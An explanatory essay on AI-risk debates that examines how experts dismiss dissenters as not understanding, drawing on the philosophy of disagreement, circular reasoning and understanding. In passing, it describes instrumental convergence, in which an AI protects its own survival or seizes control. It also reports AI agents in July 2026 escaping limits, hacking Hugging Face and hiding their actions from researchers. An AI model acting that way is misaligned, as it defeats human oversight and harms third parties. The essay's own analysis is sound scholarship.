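# Treating disagreement as proof of not understanding in debates about AI risk

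## Expert disagreement about AI risk and the question of whose opinion counts

Researchers disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe as bad as human extinction, and people on both sides blame the disagreement on their opponents not understanding the subject. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks disaster is almost certain, wrote in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) that many commentators seem "completely unaware of literature on AI Risk". Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, regards "superintelligence" (AI far more capable than any human) as a science-fiction term. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (2026), Cerf asked him about the fears of young employees at AI companies, and he answered, "They're 25 years old, they're naive, they don't do engineering work".

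Someone who disagrees about AI risk may not understand it, since many people give opinions on subjects they have never studied. But if "understanding" AI risk means little more than sharing the speaker's conclusion, anyone who disagrees counts as not understanding it, however much they know. Judging whether a disagreement comes from a lack of understanding requires some knowledge of the dispute and of what philosophers have said about disagreement in general.

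### What the two sides claim

The concerned side thinks AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe, and worries mainly that people will lose control of systems more capable than themselves. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports an example from Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on neural networks and later won a Nobel Prize. Suppose someone tells an AI to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that the best way is to get rid of people, while a really smart one would understand that the people instructing it wanted a better world for people to live in. Hinton is only partly reassured by this, because a system might still protect its own survival, or take control away from humans, as a step towards whatever goal it has. The general thesis, called instrumental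 convergence, is that agents with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, named loss of control as one of three global threats, alongside catastrophic misuse and the concentration of power, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* on 23 September 2026. He also acknowledged that the future "remains uncertain and debated". Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who has long worked on making AI systems do what their developers intend, now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

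Sceptics think the risk is negligible or the worry misguided. Yann LeCun, the third winner of that Turing Award and now head of the start-up AMI Labs, told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He gave his reasons in Seoul on 12 October, as 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He said that outside mathematics and software, today's AI does little more than replay accumulated human knowledge, and that developers can tune language models to withhold dangerous answers. He also argued that because progress comes gradually, in many fields at once, no superhuman system will suddenly appear and rule over people.

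Jordan objects to an earlier part of the argument. By his account, Hinton believes that engineers can reproduce the brain's workings in silicon, copy the result at will and pool what the copies learn, and that this will lead to superintelligence. Jordan finds none of those steps credible. His objection is about how such a system could come to exist, while the carbon dioxide example is about what it would do once it existed, so the two men could argue for a long time without addressing each other's points.

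People who doubt that AI will cause human extinction can still worry a good deal about AI. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) tells readers to stop worrying about human extinction by 2030, but he also says that AI is already doing harm.

Expert estimates of existential risk from AI range from effectively zero to 99%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites LeCun at the low end and Yampolskiy at the high end. Hinton gives odds of 10% to 20% that AI will destroy the human species within the next few decades, according to *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026). Researchers beyond these well-known figures are also divided. In a large survey of authors at a leading machine-learning conference, which Field also cites, roughly 40% of respondents gave catastrophic outcomes more than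 a 10% chance.

Recent events have done little to resolve this disagreement. In July 2026 AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped OpenAI's limits and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Hinton stresses that the agents worked out how to collaborate and hid their actions from researchers. LeCun says that they did "exactly what they've been asked to do", in test environments that were "leaky and horribly designed", and Jordan also blames bad engineering. None of them denies the hack, but they disagree about what it suggests about future AI.

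### Why there is no settled body of experts

Nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, so no expert has a record of predicting one. On most other technical questions, an outsider can ask people who have a record of getting them right. A cardiologist, for example, has seen many heart attacks, and her colleagues can check how her patients fared.

In a September interview with the BBC, Hinton called 10% a not unreasonable figure but added that nobody knows how to arrive at a sound one, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a Chinese report of the interview. He also called an estimate of 1% foolish, which is a confident claim given that admission. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, complains that Hinton's 10% to 20% is "not grounded on science". The two are less far apart than they sound on how well founded the number is, but they disagree about what to do with it. Huang wants no more predictions.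 Hinton replies, in Constantin's account, that he is pointing to a serious risk, and that you wouldn't board a bus if someone told you it had a 10% chance of crashing.

The question also spans several disciplines. Judging whether present methods can produce systems that outthink people takes expertise in machine learning, and philosophy can help with whether such systems would have goals of their own and resist correction. Economists are best placed to say how fast firms would hand work over to them, and forecasters to estimate the overall probability. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, would add sociology. He examines two scenarios in which people gradually lose their influence, and objects that both show a society moving towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although the history of technology gives reason to expect conflict and organised resistance. If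 he is right, a superb engineer could still badly misjudge the danger by not knowing how societies behave.

A person can be an expert on only some of the claims they make. Jacob Coxon, a researcher whose resignation from the AI company Anthropic set off much of the alarm of September 2026, had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. Marcus accepts him as a witness to what people inside those companies think, but considers some of his other claims outside his expertise.

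Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* puts the case for concern in its starkest form, see the lack of consensus as a sign that the field is immature. In an online supplement, *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, they write that practically every scientist on the Manhattan Project would have agreed that global thermonuclear war risked catastrophe, whereas the three Turing laureates split two to one. Experts in a mature field don't disagree like this about how a machine works. The field does seem immature, but that doesn't favour either side. LeCun also thinks it hasn't found its proper foundations, and says that AI needs an entirely new kind of system that can predict what will happen in the physical world, but he draws the opposite conclusion about the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares concede in the supplement that disagreement among experts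 does not establish their book's thesis.

### Why the choice of experts matters

Yudkowsky and Soares advise readers to study the arguments and judge for themselves. This is good advice for anyone who can follow it, but a legislator or a parent with only an hour to spare mostly can't. They have to weigh other people's opinions instead, and their conclusion then depends heavily on whose opinions they consider.

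In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together specialists in AI and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting world events, to debate the risks to humanity. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* reports that the AI specialists put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3% on average, and the superforecasters at 0.38%. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that powerful AI would exist by then, so doubts about the technology don't explain the gap. Extensive debate did not bring them much closer. The figures predate the systems of 2026 and are weak evidence of what either group would answer now, but it is still hard to decide whose estimate to trust. The specialists knew the technology, while the superforecasters' judgement was better tested, though on questions that resolve within a few years. Nobody knows how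 well that skill carries over to predicting human extinction.

Field found a similar dependence within AI. He asked 111 people with a background in the field how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Only about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme, so that group's average is unreliable. People who already fear a catastrophe also have more reason to go into safety research, so some of the agreement among safety researchers may predate their research.

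The disputants have their own ideas about who should count:

- Yampolskiy holds that expertise in developing AI is not the same as expertise in AI safety. This would disqualify many eminent sceptics.
- Jordan sets store by having built real products for real people, and objects that Hinton never created a company that did.
- The science writer Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, maintains that working in the industry makes people "less reliable commentators, not more", which disposes of Coxon and most other insiders.

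Each of these rules has some merit, but each also excludes some of the other side's best-known figures, which should make a reader suspicious. Applied evenly, Yampolskiy's rule would exclude Hinton, who is on the concerned side but made his name building neural networks. Jordan's would admit Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who sell products to many real people and also warn of disaster. Ball's would exclude LeCun, who runs an AI company.

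### Peers, evidence and a restaurant bill

Philosophers usually approach disagreement through a much smaller case that David Christensen made famous. In one version, Ana and Ben are having dinner with two friends. The bill comes to $150, and the four agree to add a 20% tip and split the total equally. Ana and Ben each work out the share in their heads. Ana gets $45 and Ben gets $43. Over years of such dinners, each has been right about 95% of the time, and tonight both are sober and wide awake.

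Ben is then Ana's **epistemic peer**, someone about as likely as she is to be right on a question. She has to judge this before she learns his answer. If she could demote him afterwards for getting it "wrong", she would never meet a peer who disagreed with her.

**First-order evidence** bears on the disputed question itself. Here it consists of the printed total, the agreed tip, and the number of diners. **Higher-order evidence** bears on how well someone, including oneself, has judged the first-order evidence. It includes Ben's track record, the fact that he drank no wine, and the disagreement itself, from which Ana can conclude that at least one of them has made a mistake.

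Before Ben spoke, she could be 95% confident in her answer. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that she is right and he is wrong is 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0475, and the chance of the reverse is the same. The chance that both are wrong, with different answers, is at most 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0025. So once she knows that the answers differ, the probability that hers is correct is about 0.0475 ÷ 0.0975, a little under 50%, and she should check it with a calculator. Moving one's confidence towards that of a disagreeing peer is called **conciliation**.

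On the rival view, **steadfastness**, a person can reasonably keep her confidence when a peer disagrees. Ana correctly added $30 to $150 and took a quarter of the $180 to get $45, and Ben's mistake doesn't change that. But Ben feels just as sure of $43 and could defend himself in the same words. Conciliation has awkward consequences too, because someone who always practised it would have few firm opinions on contested questions in politics or philosophy. She could hardly be firm about conciliation itself, since philosophers also disagree about that.

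Hinton may be a real example of conciliation. Yudkowsky and Soares say in their supplement that his "independent personal assessment" puts the odds of AI killing everyone above 50%, far higher than the 10% to 20% reported in the press. The two figures are consistent if the first is his estimate from the arguments alone and the second is his estimate after allowing for colleagues who see less danger.

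The restaurant case is easy because the diners can compare their records on earlier bills and check the total with a calculator. The AI dispute has no equivalent of either. Hinton and LeCun won the same prize for work on the same technology, so they look like peers as judges of neural networks, but there is no test of whether they are peers as judges of extinction risk. With so little else to go on, it is tempting to judge the other person's reliability by the answer he gives.

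Sometimes a person's answer alone is a fair reason to trust them less. Suppose Ben had said that each person owed $450. One share would then exceed the whole bill, so Ana would have no reason to move toward his answer. She could conclude that he had misread something or was joking, whatever his record, and Ben himself would see why once she pointed it out. With his actual answer of $43, however, Ana's only evidence against it is her own calculation. Some philosophers defend an independence principle, under which she may not use that disputed reasoning to trust Ben less.

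Both sides of the AI dispute tend to treat the other's estimate as so absurd that it discredits whoever gives it. LeCun calls Amodei "completely deluded", and Hinton thinks 1% is a foolish number. At most one side can be right about the risk, and it's possible that neither is entitled to dismiss the other this way. When may disagreement itself count against the person who disagrees?

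## The steps of the argument and where it becomes circular

Ana could fairly dismiss an answer of $450, because anyone who can split a bill would see that it was impossible. People who dismiss their opponents in the AI dispute often reason in a similar way. Writing out their reasoning in full makes it easier to assess. Let C be the speaker's conclusion, either that AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe or that the risk is negligible.

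1. Everyone who understands the problem accepts C.
2. This person rejects C.
3. So this person does not understand the problem.
4. So this person's dissent has no weight.
5. So there is no informed dissent from C, which supports C.

Few people spell out all five steps. Someone who says "if he understood it, he'd agree" covers the first three and leaves the listener to supply the rest.

Steps 1 to 3 are valid, meaning that step 3 must be true if steps 1 and 2 are. The same pattern is harmless elsewhere. For example, if everyone who can read Korean can read this street sign, and Tom can't read it, then Tom can't read Korean. Step 2 is rarely in doubt, since dissenters usually say they disagree. The argument therefore depends on how the speaker knows step 1.

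Step 4 needs the extra premise that people who don't understand a problem have no useful opinion about it. This is mostly reasonable, but a patient who doesn't know why his doctor thinks a drug is dangerous can still pass on the warning.

If everyone who understands accepts C, then nobody who understands rejects it. The speaker could have said this without mentioning any particular dissenter, although in step 5 it looks like a finding from the other four steps. The only new claim in step 5 is that this unanimity supports C, and whether it does depends again on the ground for step 1.

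### Definition, generalisation and assumption

A speaker may use "understanding the problem" to mean something that includes accepting C. Step 1 is then true by definition, like "all bachelors are unmarried", and no survey of experts could refute it. But step 3 becomes much weaker than it sounds, because a dissenter who lacks "understanding" in this sense may still have read every paper on the subject and be able to explain them all. Step 4 no longer follows, because nobody has shown that he lacks any knowledge or skill. The Victorian philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *A System of Logic*, described this kind of mistake, in which something true in one sense of a word "is reasoned on as if it were true in another sense". Philosophers argue about whether understanding, in some ordinary sense, can require agreement, but a speaker can't settle that by defining the word that way.

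The definition also makes step 5 worthless as support for C, because it guarantees the unanimity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives a parallel example. Everyone agrees that murder is wrong, but people dispute whether capital punishment is murder. Someone who argues that capital punishment is wrong because it is murder uses the word "murder" to assume the answer to that dispute. Someone in the AI dispute can use the word "understand" in the same way.

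Step 1 could instead be a generalisation from people whose understanding has been tested in another way. Suppose researchers write an exam on how current AI systems work and on the main arguments about their dangers, and mark it without regard to whether a candidate finds those arguments convincing. Two hundred people pass, and all of them accept C. If a woman who has never sat the exam rejects C, it is reasonable to expect that she would fail. The researchers can check by giving her the exam, and if she passes, step 1 is false.

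Mill thought that even this sort of reasoning was circular if it started from the general statement. Nobody can be sure that all men are mortal, he argued, without already being sure that Socrates is. The Logic Museum reprints the passage with a reply from its editor, Edward Buckner, who points out that an examiner marking anonymous papers can know that all the candidates passed without knowing that Susan was a candidate. Mill's own solution was that the real evidence for the mortality of the Duke of Wellington, who was then alive, was the deaths of John, Thomas and everyone else who had died. He held that "all men are mortal" only recorded that evidence. Likewise, the real evidence against the untested dissenter is the two hundred exam results. A speaker who has only three results, or none, doesn't gain any evidence by saying "everyone".

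Step 5 is not circular on this ground. Agreement among people who passed a fair exam is some evidence for C, though less if they all learned the subject from the same few teachers. But all the support comes from the exam results, and dismissing the dissenter adds none because there are still two hundred results, as there were before she spoke.

IAI's *Scientific consensus needs dissent* describes how Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science, answers people who publicly reject the consensus on climate change. She found that they had not contributed to the peer-reviewed literature on climate science, even if they had doctorates in other fields. A scientist could in principle publish in that literature and still reject the consensus, so she is not dismissing these people merely for dissenting. Her argument would become circular if journals turned papers down because of their conclusions. Cardiff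 University's *Am I in an echo chamber?* makes a similar distinction. Medical researchers exclude many people but are supposed to admit anyone who demonstrates enough knowledge, whereas members of an echo chamber dismiss outsiders for being outsiders.

A fair test of understanding may be hard to find. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen uses the term "cognitive islands" for fields in which only an expert can recognise an expert. Outsiders have no test of their own and can't borrow one from a neighbouring field. The question of extinction from AI comes close to this, since nobody has a record of answering it correctly. A speaker who can't test the dissenter's understanding will be tempted to judge it by whether the dissenter accepts C, the one thing the speaker feels sure of.

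The speaker then reasons that C is true and obvious to anyone who understands the problem, so anyone who rejects it must have missed something. These are two separate assumptions, because a claim can be true without being obvious. Most geologists rejected continental drift for decades after Alfred Wegener proposed it in 1912, and many made the competent objection that he could not convincingly explain what moved the continents.

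Assuming C can be harmless through step 4. A teacher who knows that 7 × 8 is 56 can conclude that a pupil who writes 54 has made a mistake. The independence principle concerns whether one may reason this way when the answer is in dispute. But if the speaker goes on to step 5, the argument becomes circular, because the speaker uses C to establish step 1, step 1 to establish that there is no informed dissent, and the absence of informed dissent to support C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates circular reasoning with an example from Descartes, in which people believe the Bible because it is the word of God and believe in God because the Bible tells them to. The teacher would be reasoning the same way if she judged which pupils were competent by whether they wrote 56, and then cited their agreement as further evidence that 56 was correct.

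In a **circular dismissal**, the speaker gives a dissenter's opinion less weight for not understanding, and the only ground for saying they don't understand is that they dissent. Unlike a generalisation from independent tests, the definition and the assumption both lead to circular dismissals, because the speaker has learned nothing about the dissenter except their answer.

### One hundred specialists

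Suppose that 100 specialists have read the same literature on AI risk, and that 60 accept C and 40 reject it. One of the 60 declares that anyone who really understood the literature would accept C. This excludes the 40 who reject C, so support for C rises from 60 out of 100 to 60 out of 60, even though nobody has read anything new or changed their mind. If one of the 40 makes the opposite declaration, that excludes the 60 instead, and 40 out of 40 reject C.

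| Who counts as understanding | Accept C | Reject C | Share accepting C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who read the literature | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Only those who accept C | 60 | 0 | 100% |
| Only those who reject C | 0 | 40 | 0% |

The two speakers use the same form of argument to support opposite conclusions, so the form supports neither. Each reasons validly from step 1 to step 3. But their versions of step 1 can't both be true in the same sense of "understand" unless none of the 100 understands the literature.

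The number of people who disagree makes no difference. If 99 specialists accepted C and one rejected it, the one could still claim that everyone who understood the issue agreed with him, because he would count the other 99 as not understanding it. He could claim this whether C was true or false, so the supposed agreement is no evidence about C.

An exam is different because nobody knows the result beforehand. Suppose 50 of the 100 people pass an exam that favours neither answer. Only 40 people reject C, so at least 10 of those who passed must accept it, and all 50 might. If 45 do, people who accept C have some reason to be encouraged, but they should worry if only 20 do. Even with 45, step 1 would be false, because five people who passed reject C.

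The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists the simpler mistake of relying on only some of the authorities when they are divided. Someone who said "I'm going with the 60 and ignoring the 40" would be making this mistake openly. Redefining "understand" so that it excludes people who disagree makes the same mistake harder to notice, because the authorities no longer look divided.

### Related fallacies

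Circular dismissal is a form of begging the question, which means assuming what one is supposed to prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes begging the question as an epistemic fault rather than a logical one, meaning that it concerns reasons for belief. That fits this argument, whose first three steps are valid. Unlike begging the question in general, which doesn't require an opponent, circular dismissal also removes a person from the debate. This does some harm even if the speaker never reaches step 5.

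A circular dismissal also resembles an ad hominem argument, in which a speaker uses something discreditable about a person against that person's view. In the encyclopedia's example, people reject Thompson's plan for some wetlands because the police once arrested her for hunting without a licence. The arrest is irrelevant to the plan, but it is a real event separate from the plan, whereas in a circular dismissal the only discreditable thing about Thompson would be the plan itself.

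The best-known similar argument is "no true Scotsman". In 1975 the philosopher Antony Flew imagined a Scottish chauvinist who reads about a sex maniac in Sidcup, England, and declares that no Scot would do such a thing. A week later he reads that Angus McSporran of Aberdeen has behaved even worse. He doesn't withdraw his claim, but says that no *true* Scotsman would do such a thing. A speaker treats an informed dissenter the same way when he decides that the dissenter doesn't *really* understand. Flew's chauvinist, however, began with a claim that a counterexample could refute, while someone who defines understanding as agreement from the outset never made such a claim. The chauvinist also wants only to protect the good name of Scots. He doesn't go on to cite true Scotsmen as authorities, as a speaker who reaches step 5 does with the people who "understand".

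A speaker can also switch between the two kinds of claim. *Here be Dragons* (Boudry, 2011) describes a tactic that the philosopher Nicholas Shackel named the "motte and bailey", after a medieval castle with a strong tower (the motte) beside pleasant but exposed land (the bailey). A debater takes an attractive position that is hard to defend, retreats to a dull but safe one when challenged, and later returns to the first. "No informed person doubts C" sounds like a finding about informed people. When someone names an informed person who doubts C, the speaker can retreat to a definition of "informed" that excludes anyone who doubts C, then go back to presenting the claim as a finding.

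Charles Stevenson's 1938 idea of persuasive definition may explain why someone would redefine "understand" instead of inventing a new word. A persuasive definition changes what a familiar word applies to but keeps the praise or blame that the word carries. Aberdein (1997), in *Persuasive Definition*, quotes a joke by Aldous Huxley about brewers who praise "true temperance", by which they mean a bottle of claret with each meal and three double whiskies after dinner. If a speaker used a new word, "C-grasp", to mean knowing the literature and accepting C, a dissenter would certainly lack C-grasp, but few listeners would think less of him for it.

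Aberdein accepts a persuasive definition if the speaker makes clear which theory it comes from and justifies it. He also wants a reason for attaching the new meaning to the old word instead of a new one. The other side may be choosing a convenient definition too. In Stevenson's example, two people argue about whether a friend is cultured. One points to the friend's poor education and few literary references, and the other to his imagination and originality. Stevenson treats only the friend's defender as redefining "culture", but ICAR's *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition* objects that the critic has picked a definition as well. An engineer who insists that understanding AI risk just means knowing how the systems work could be open to the same objection. Stevenson's idea doesn't cover every circular dismissal, though, because a speaker can assume that C is true and still use "understand"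 in its everyday sense.

In the 1940s, C. S. Lewis gave the name Bulverism to the habit of assuming that someone is wrong and then explaining how he came to be wrong. He named it after an invented character, Ezekiel Bulver, who at the age of five heard his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replied, "Oh you say that because you are a man". Lewis wrote that if a man believes he has a large bank balance, the way to find out whether he is deceiving himself is to do the sum, and his psychology is worth discussing only if the sum comes out wrong. A circular dismissal that rests on the truth of C also starts by assuming that the other person is wrong. But a Bulverist offers a cause for the supposed mistake, and that cause may be a fact. Bulver's father was a man, although his claim about triangles was true. Someone who makes a circular dismissal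 only infers a lack of understanding from the person's answer. This inference can seem more reasonable than Mrs Bulver's remark, because competence is relevant to whether a person is right.

### Theories that explain their critics

Popper (1957), in *Science*, recalled that admirers of Marx and Freud in Vienna in 1919 said unbelievers refused to see the truth, either because it was against their class interest or because of repressions that no analyst had yet treated. Popper once described a case to the psychologist Alfred Adler that didn't seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained it at once, though he had never seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that Adler would presumably now add this case to that experience.

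Someone who has used this circular argument to dismiss a thousand dissenters can also say sincerely that, in her experience, people who reject C never understand the problem. Each new dissenter then seems to confirm step 1, although she used step 1 to classify all the others.

Popper criticised theories that fitted whatever happened. A claim about the dangers of AI need not be like that, even if some people defend it badly. In a chapter they wrote together, Boudry and Johan Braeckman distinguish two ways in which a belief can become safe from criticism. An "immunizing strategy" is an argument that defenders bring in from outside the theory, while an "epistemic defense mechanism" is part of the theory itself. Freud's explanation of his critics is a defence mechanism, because his theory of repression predicts that people will resist hearing about it. Neither the claim that AI could cause a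 catastrophe nor the claim that it couldn't implies anything about why people doubt it. Circular dismissal is therefore an immunizing strategy, and either side could give it up without changing its views about AI.

Boudry also discusses magical rituals, which may be an even closer parallel. Anthropologists have found that people often judge whether a ritual or a shaman was genuine by the result, such as whether a patient recovers. If the patient doesn't recover, they conclude that someone performed the ritual wrongly, so no failure counts against their belief that genuine rituals work. In the same way, no expert's disagreement can count against "Real experts accept C" if the speaker identifies real experts by their answers. One difference is that believers in the ritual can observe the patient's health, while the speaker has only the experts' answers to go by.

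### When the dissenter is wrong

Someone whose disagreement is dismissed with a circular argument may still be mistaken. Popper made a similar point about pseudo-science, which he said "may happen to stumble on the truth". Suppose C is the claim that AI poses a serious risk. One of the 40 specialists rejects C because he has misread a paper and thinks it proves that operators can always switch a system off. A colleague who has never asked for his reasons says that he would agree if he understood. Her dismissal is circular, but he does misunderstand the paper, and C may well be true.

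If someone points out that her reasoning is circular, she loses her reason for discounting him, though she could find a better one by asking why he rejects C. She can no longer claim that 60 out of 60 informed people agree with her. But pointing out the circularity doesn't refute whatever arguments persuaded the 60 people who accept C. Exposing the mistake is therefore not evidence about whether AI is safe or dangerous, whichever side made it.

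## Whether understanding a claim can require accepting it

Someone accused of circular dismissal could reply that understanding certain claims requires accepting them. If a woman says that squares have five sides, you can conclude from that alone that she doesn't know what "square" means. If C were such a claim, step 1 of the argument, that everyone who understands the problem accepts C, would be true for a legitimate reason. This is the best defence of the argument, and whether it works depends on what "understand" means.

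### Four senses of "understand"

The Monty Hall problem, which takes its name from an American game-show host, helps to separate the senses. There is a car behind one of three doors and a goat behind each of the others. You pick a door. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to show you a goat, and offers to let you switch to the last one. The surprising claim is that switching wins the car two times out of three. A person might understand this claim in any of four senses:

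- She grasps what someone who makes the claim is saying.
- She knows the main arguments for and against it, and the replies to them.
- She sees why it is true. Her first pick is right one time in three, and whenever it is wrong the car must be behind the last door.
- She has the skill to do new work on the subject, such as solving a version with a hundred doors that nobody has shown her.

A person can understand a claim without seeing why it is true. When Andrew Vázsonyi told his friend, the mathematician Paul Erdős, that switching doors improves the odds of winning in the Monty Hall problem, Erdős refused to believe it. By Vázsonyi's account, the argument didn't persuade him, though a computer simulation later did. Erdős understood the claim, had heard the argument for it, and was as skilled in probability as almost anyone alive, but he didn't see why it was true.

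In the AI dispute, Yampolskiy complains that commentators don't know the literature, which is about knowing the arguments. Jordan complains that worried young employees don't do engineering, which is about skill. Either complaint may be unfair to particular people, but neither reading the literature nor building a working system requires a particular view about extinction. Seeing why a claim is true is different, because it is possible only if the claim is true.

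### Seeing why a claim is true

According to Hu (2021), in *The Epistemic Value of Understanding-why*, understanding why something is so takes at least three true beliefs: that it is so, that something else is so, and that the first is so because of the second. For example, nobody can understand why a bridge collapsed if it is still standing. Some philosophers, including Linda Zagzebski and Jonathan Kvanvig, have held that some kinds of understanding do not require truth. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge*, argues against them that understanding requires truth just as knowledge does. The requirement is hard to deny, at least for understanding *why*.

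If AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe, LeCun doesn't understand why it does, whatever he has read, because he doesn't believe that it does. If AI doesn't pose such a risk, nobody can understand why it does, including Hinton. He also doesn't understand why the risk is negligible, because he doesn't believe that it is. You therefore have to know whether AI poses a serious risk before you can know which of them lacks understanding in this sense, so that lack of understanding can't be evidence about the risk.

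Feeling that one sees why a claim is true is weak evidence that one understands it. Grimm also argues that understanding isn't transparent, meaning that people can't always tell whether they have it. Accepting a true claim isn't enough for understanding either, because someone who believes it on a friend's recommendation doesn't see why it is true. A speaker who counted only people who see why AI is dangerous as understanding the claim would have to exclude many of his own allies.

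People can easily start using "understand" in this sense without noticing. Suppose an engineer called Dana doubts that people will lose control of AI, and a critic says that she doesn't understand the problem. Most listeners will assume that she hasn't heard of instrumental convergence, or has misunderstood it. So Dana explains it, using Hinton's carbon dioxide example, and goes through the usual objections and replies. The critic can't find anything wrong with her account, but he says that if she *really* understood it, she'd see why it's so dangerous.

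He first suggested that she didn't grasp the claim or know the arguments, but now he means that she doesn't see why the claim is true. If he is right about the danger, then she doesn't understand it in this sense. But the listeners may still discount her opinion as if she had never read anything on the subject. A sceptic could do the same to an engineer who knows all the limitations of language models and is worried anyway, by telling her that if she really understood those limitations, she would see why the models were harmless.

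People can switch from one sense of "understand" to another in good faith, because the senses usually go together. A pupil who doesn't see why the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees usually can't state the proof either. Erdős was an exception, which is partly why his case is memorable.

### Can anyone understand "every vixen is a vixen" and reject it?

The defence is more likely to succeed if "understand" means grasping what someone is saying. A person who accepts that Mary ate the apple and the pear, but won't accept that Mary ate the apple, doesn't seem to know what "and" means. Some philosophers say this is because being disposed to make such inferences is part of understanding "and". They call this connection an understanding–assent link.

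Timothy Williamson attacked the idea in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007). *Is anything knowable on the basis of understanding alone?* (2011), a course handout on his argument, reproduces his description of the view he rejects. On that view, people who appear to reject certain sentences can't take part in the discussion because they lack the linguistic competence for it. This view applies step 1 to logic, where that step should work best.

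Williamson imagines two men who reject "Every vixen is a vixen", a sentence that looks as hard to deny as any. Peter thinks that "every F is a G" implies that there are some Fs. He also believes a conspiracy theory that there are no foxes, so he thinks the sentence is false. Stephen has a theory of vagueness on which some instances of the generalisation, such as one about a borderline vixen, are neither true nor false. He concludes that the whole sentence is neither true nor false.

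Peter and Stephen can hold their views without meaning something unusual by "every". Williamson supposes that both have published articles on the logic of the word and insist they are using it in its ordinary English sense. They also use it in conversation with their neighbours without confusion. He describes them as competent speakers who are "a bit odd in some of their views". A person can have a false theory about a word and still use it with its ordinary meaning. Otherwise, linguists who disagreed about "every" could never both be speaking English.

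Peter and Stephen are invented, but Vann McGee was a distinguished logician who rejected one of the best-known rules in logic. Modus ponens is the rule that from "if A, then B" and "A" one may infer "B". McGee (1985), in *A Counterexample to Modus Ponens*, considers the American presidential election of 1980, in which the Republican Ronald Reagan was far ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter in the polls, and another Republican, John Anderson, was a distant third. People who had seen the polls had good reason to believe two things:

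1. If a Republican wins, then if it's not Reagan who wins, it will be Anderson.
2. A Republican will win.

By modus ponens, they should have concluded that if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would. But they had no reason to believe this, because Carter was much more likely to win than Anderson. Suppose the chances were 90% for Reagan, 9% for Carter and 1% for Anderson. The first premise is certain, since there are only two Republicans, and the second has a 91% chance of being true. But if Reagan loses, the chance that Anderson wins is only 1 in 10.

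McGee still accepted modus ponens for simple conditionals, those without a second "if" inside them. He thought logicians had generalised too quickly from simple examples. He also proved that, given modest assumptions, modus ponens conflicts with another attractive rule, which goes from "if A and B, then C" to "if A, then if B, then C". Both rules can hold without exceptions only when "if" has the meaning that logic textbooks often give it, on which "If Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will" is true simply because Reagan wins.

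Most philosophers think modus ponens is valid, and they are still publishing explanations of what goes wrong in McGee's examples. Williamson's argument doesn't depend on who is right. If the examples work, people can understand "if" without accepting every instance of modus ponens, because some instances are invalid. If the examples fail, McGee was mistaken about modus ponens, but it would be absurd to say that he didn't know what "if" meant.

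However, McGee still accepted modus ponens in simple cases. Someone who thinks understanding requires assent could say that understanding "if" requires only that much. To refute this, Williamson needs a dissenter who rejects modus ponens even in simple cases.

### Boghossian's reply

Paul Boghossian, the main defender of a link between understanding and assent against Williamson, thinks no one can understand "and" without feeling the pull of the inference from "Mary ate the apple and the pear" to "Mary ate the apple". Boghossian (2020), in *Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori*, borrows Christopher Peacocke's idea that an inference can be "primitively compelling", meaning compelling when considered on its own. A person can find an inference primitively compelling and still reject it for theoretical reasons, much as someone who has measured two lines in an optical illusion still sees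 one as longer. So in Boghossian's view, understanding "and" doesn't require accepting the inference after considering everything else.

The two philosophers argue about an imaginary expert, whom Boghossian (2020) calls Vanna in *Reply to Williamson on Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori*. In his version, Vanna decides that the inference has problems in some remote field such as quantum mechanics, and stops accepting it. At first she still sees why everyone else is tempted to accept it, and both philosophers agree that at this stage she understands "and".

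Williamson then supposes that the temptation gradually disappears. Vanna feels that she has struggled free of a common fallacy. She remembers what it was like to make the inference, expects other people to make it, and can discuss it with them fluently. Williamson says that she still understands "and", but Boghossian doubts it. He says that if she can't see why anyone would find the inference compelling, she may be using a closely related concept instead. He asks us to imagine a child learning the word "and" who refuses to infer that Mary ate the apple but gives no reason. Nobody would say that the child had mastered the word. Boghossian concludes that Vanna seems to understand it only because she once had a sophisticated theory.

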